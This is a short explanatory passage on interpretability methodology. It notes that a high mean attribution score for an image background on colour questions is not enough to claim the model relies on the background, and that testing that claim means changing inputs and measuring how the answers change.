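Researchers can correctly report that the background has the highest mean attribution score on a set of colour questions without changing any inputs. To support the claim that the model uses the background to answer those questions, they need to change the inputs and measure the effect on its answers.
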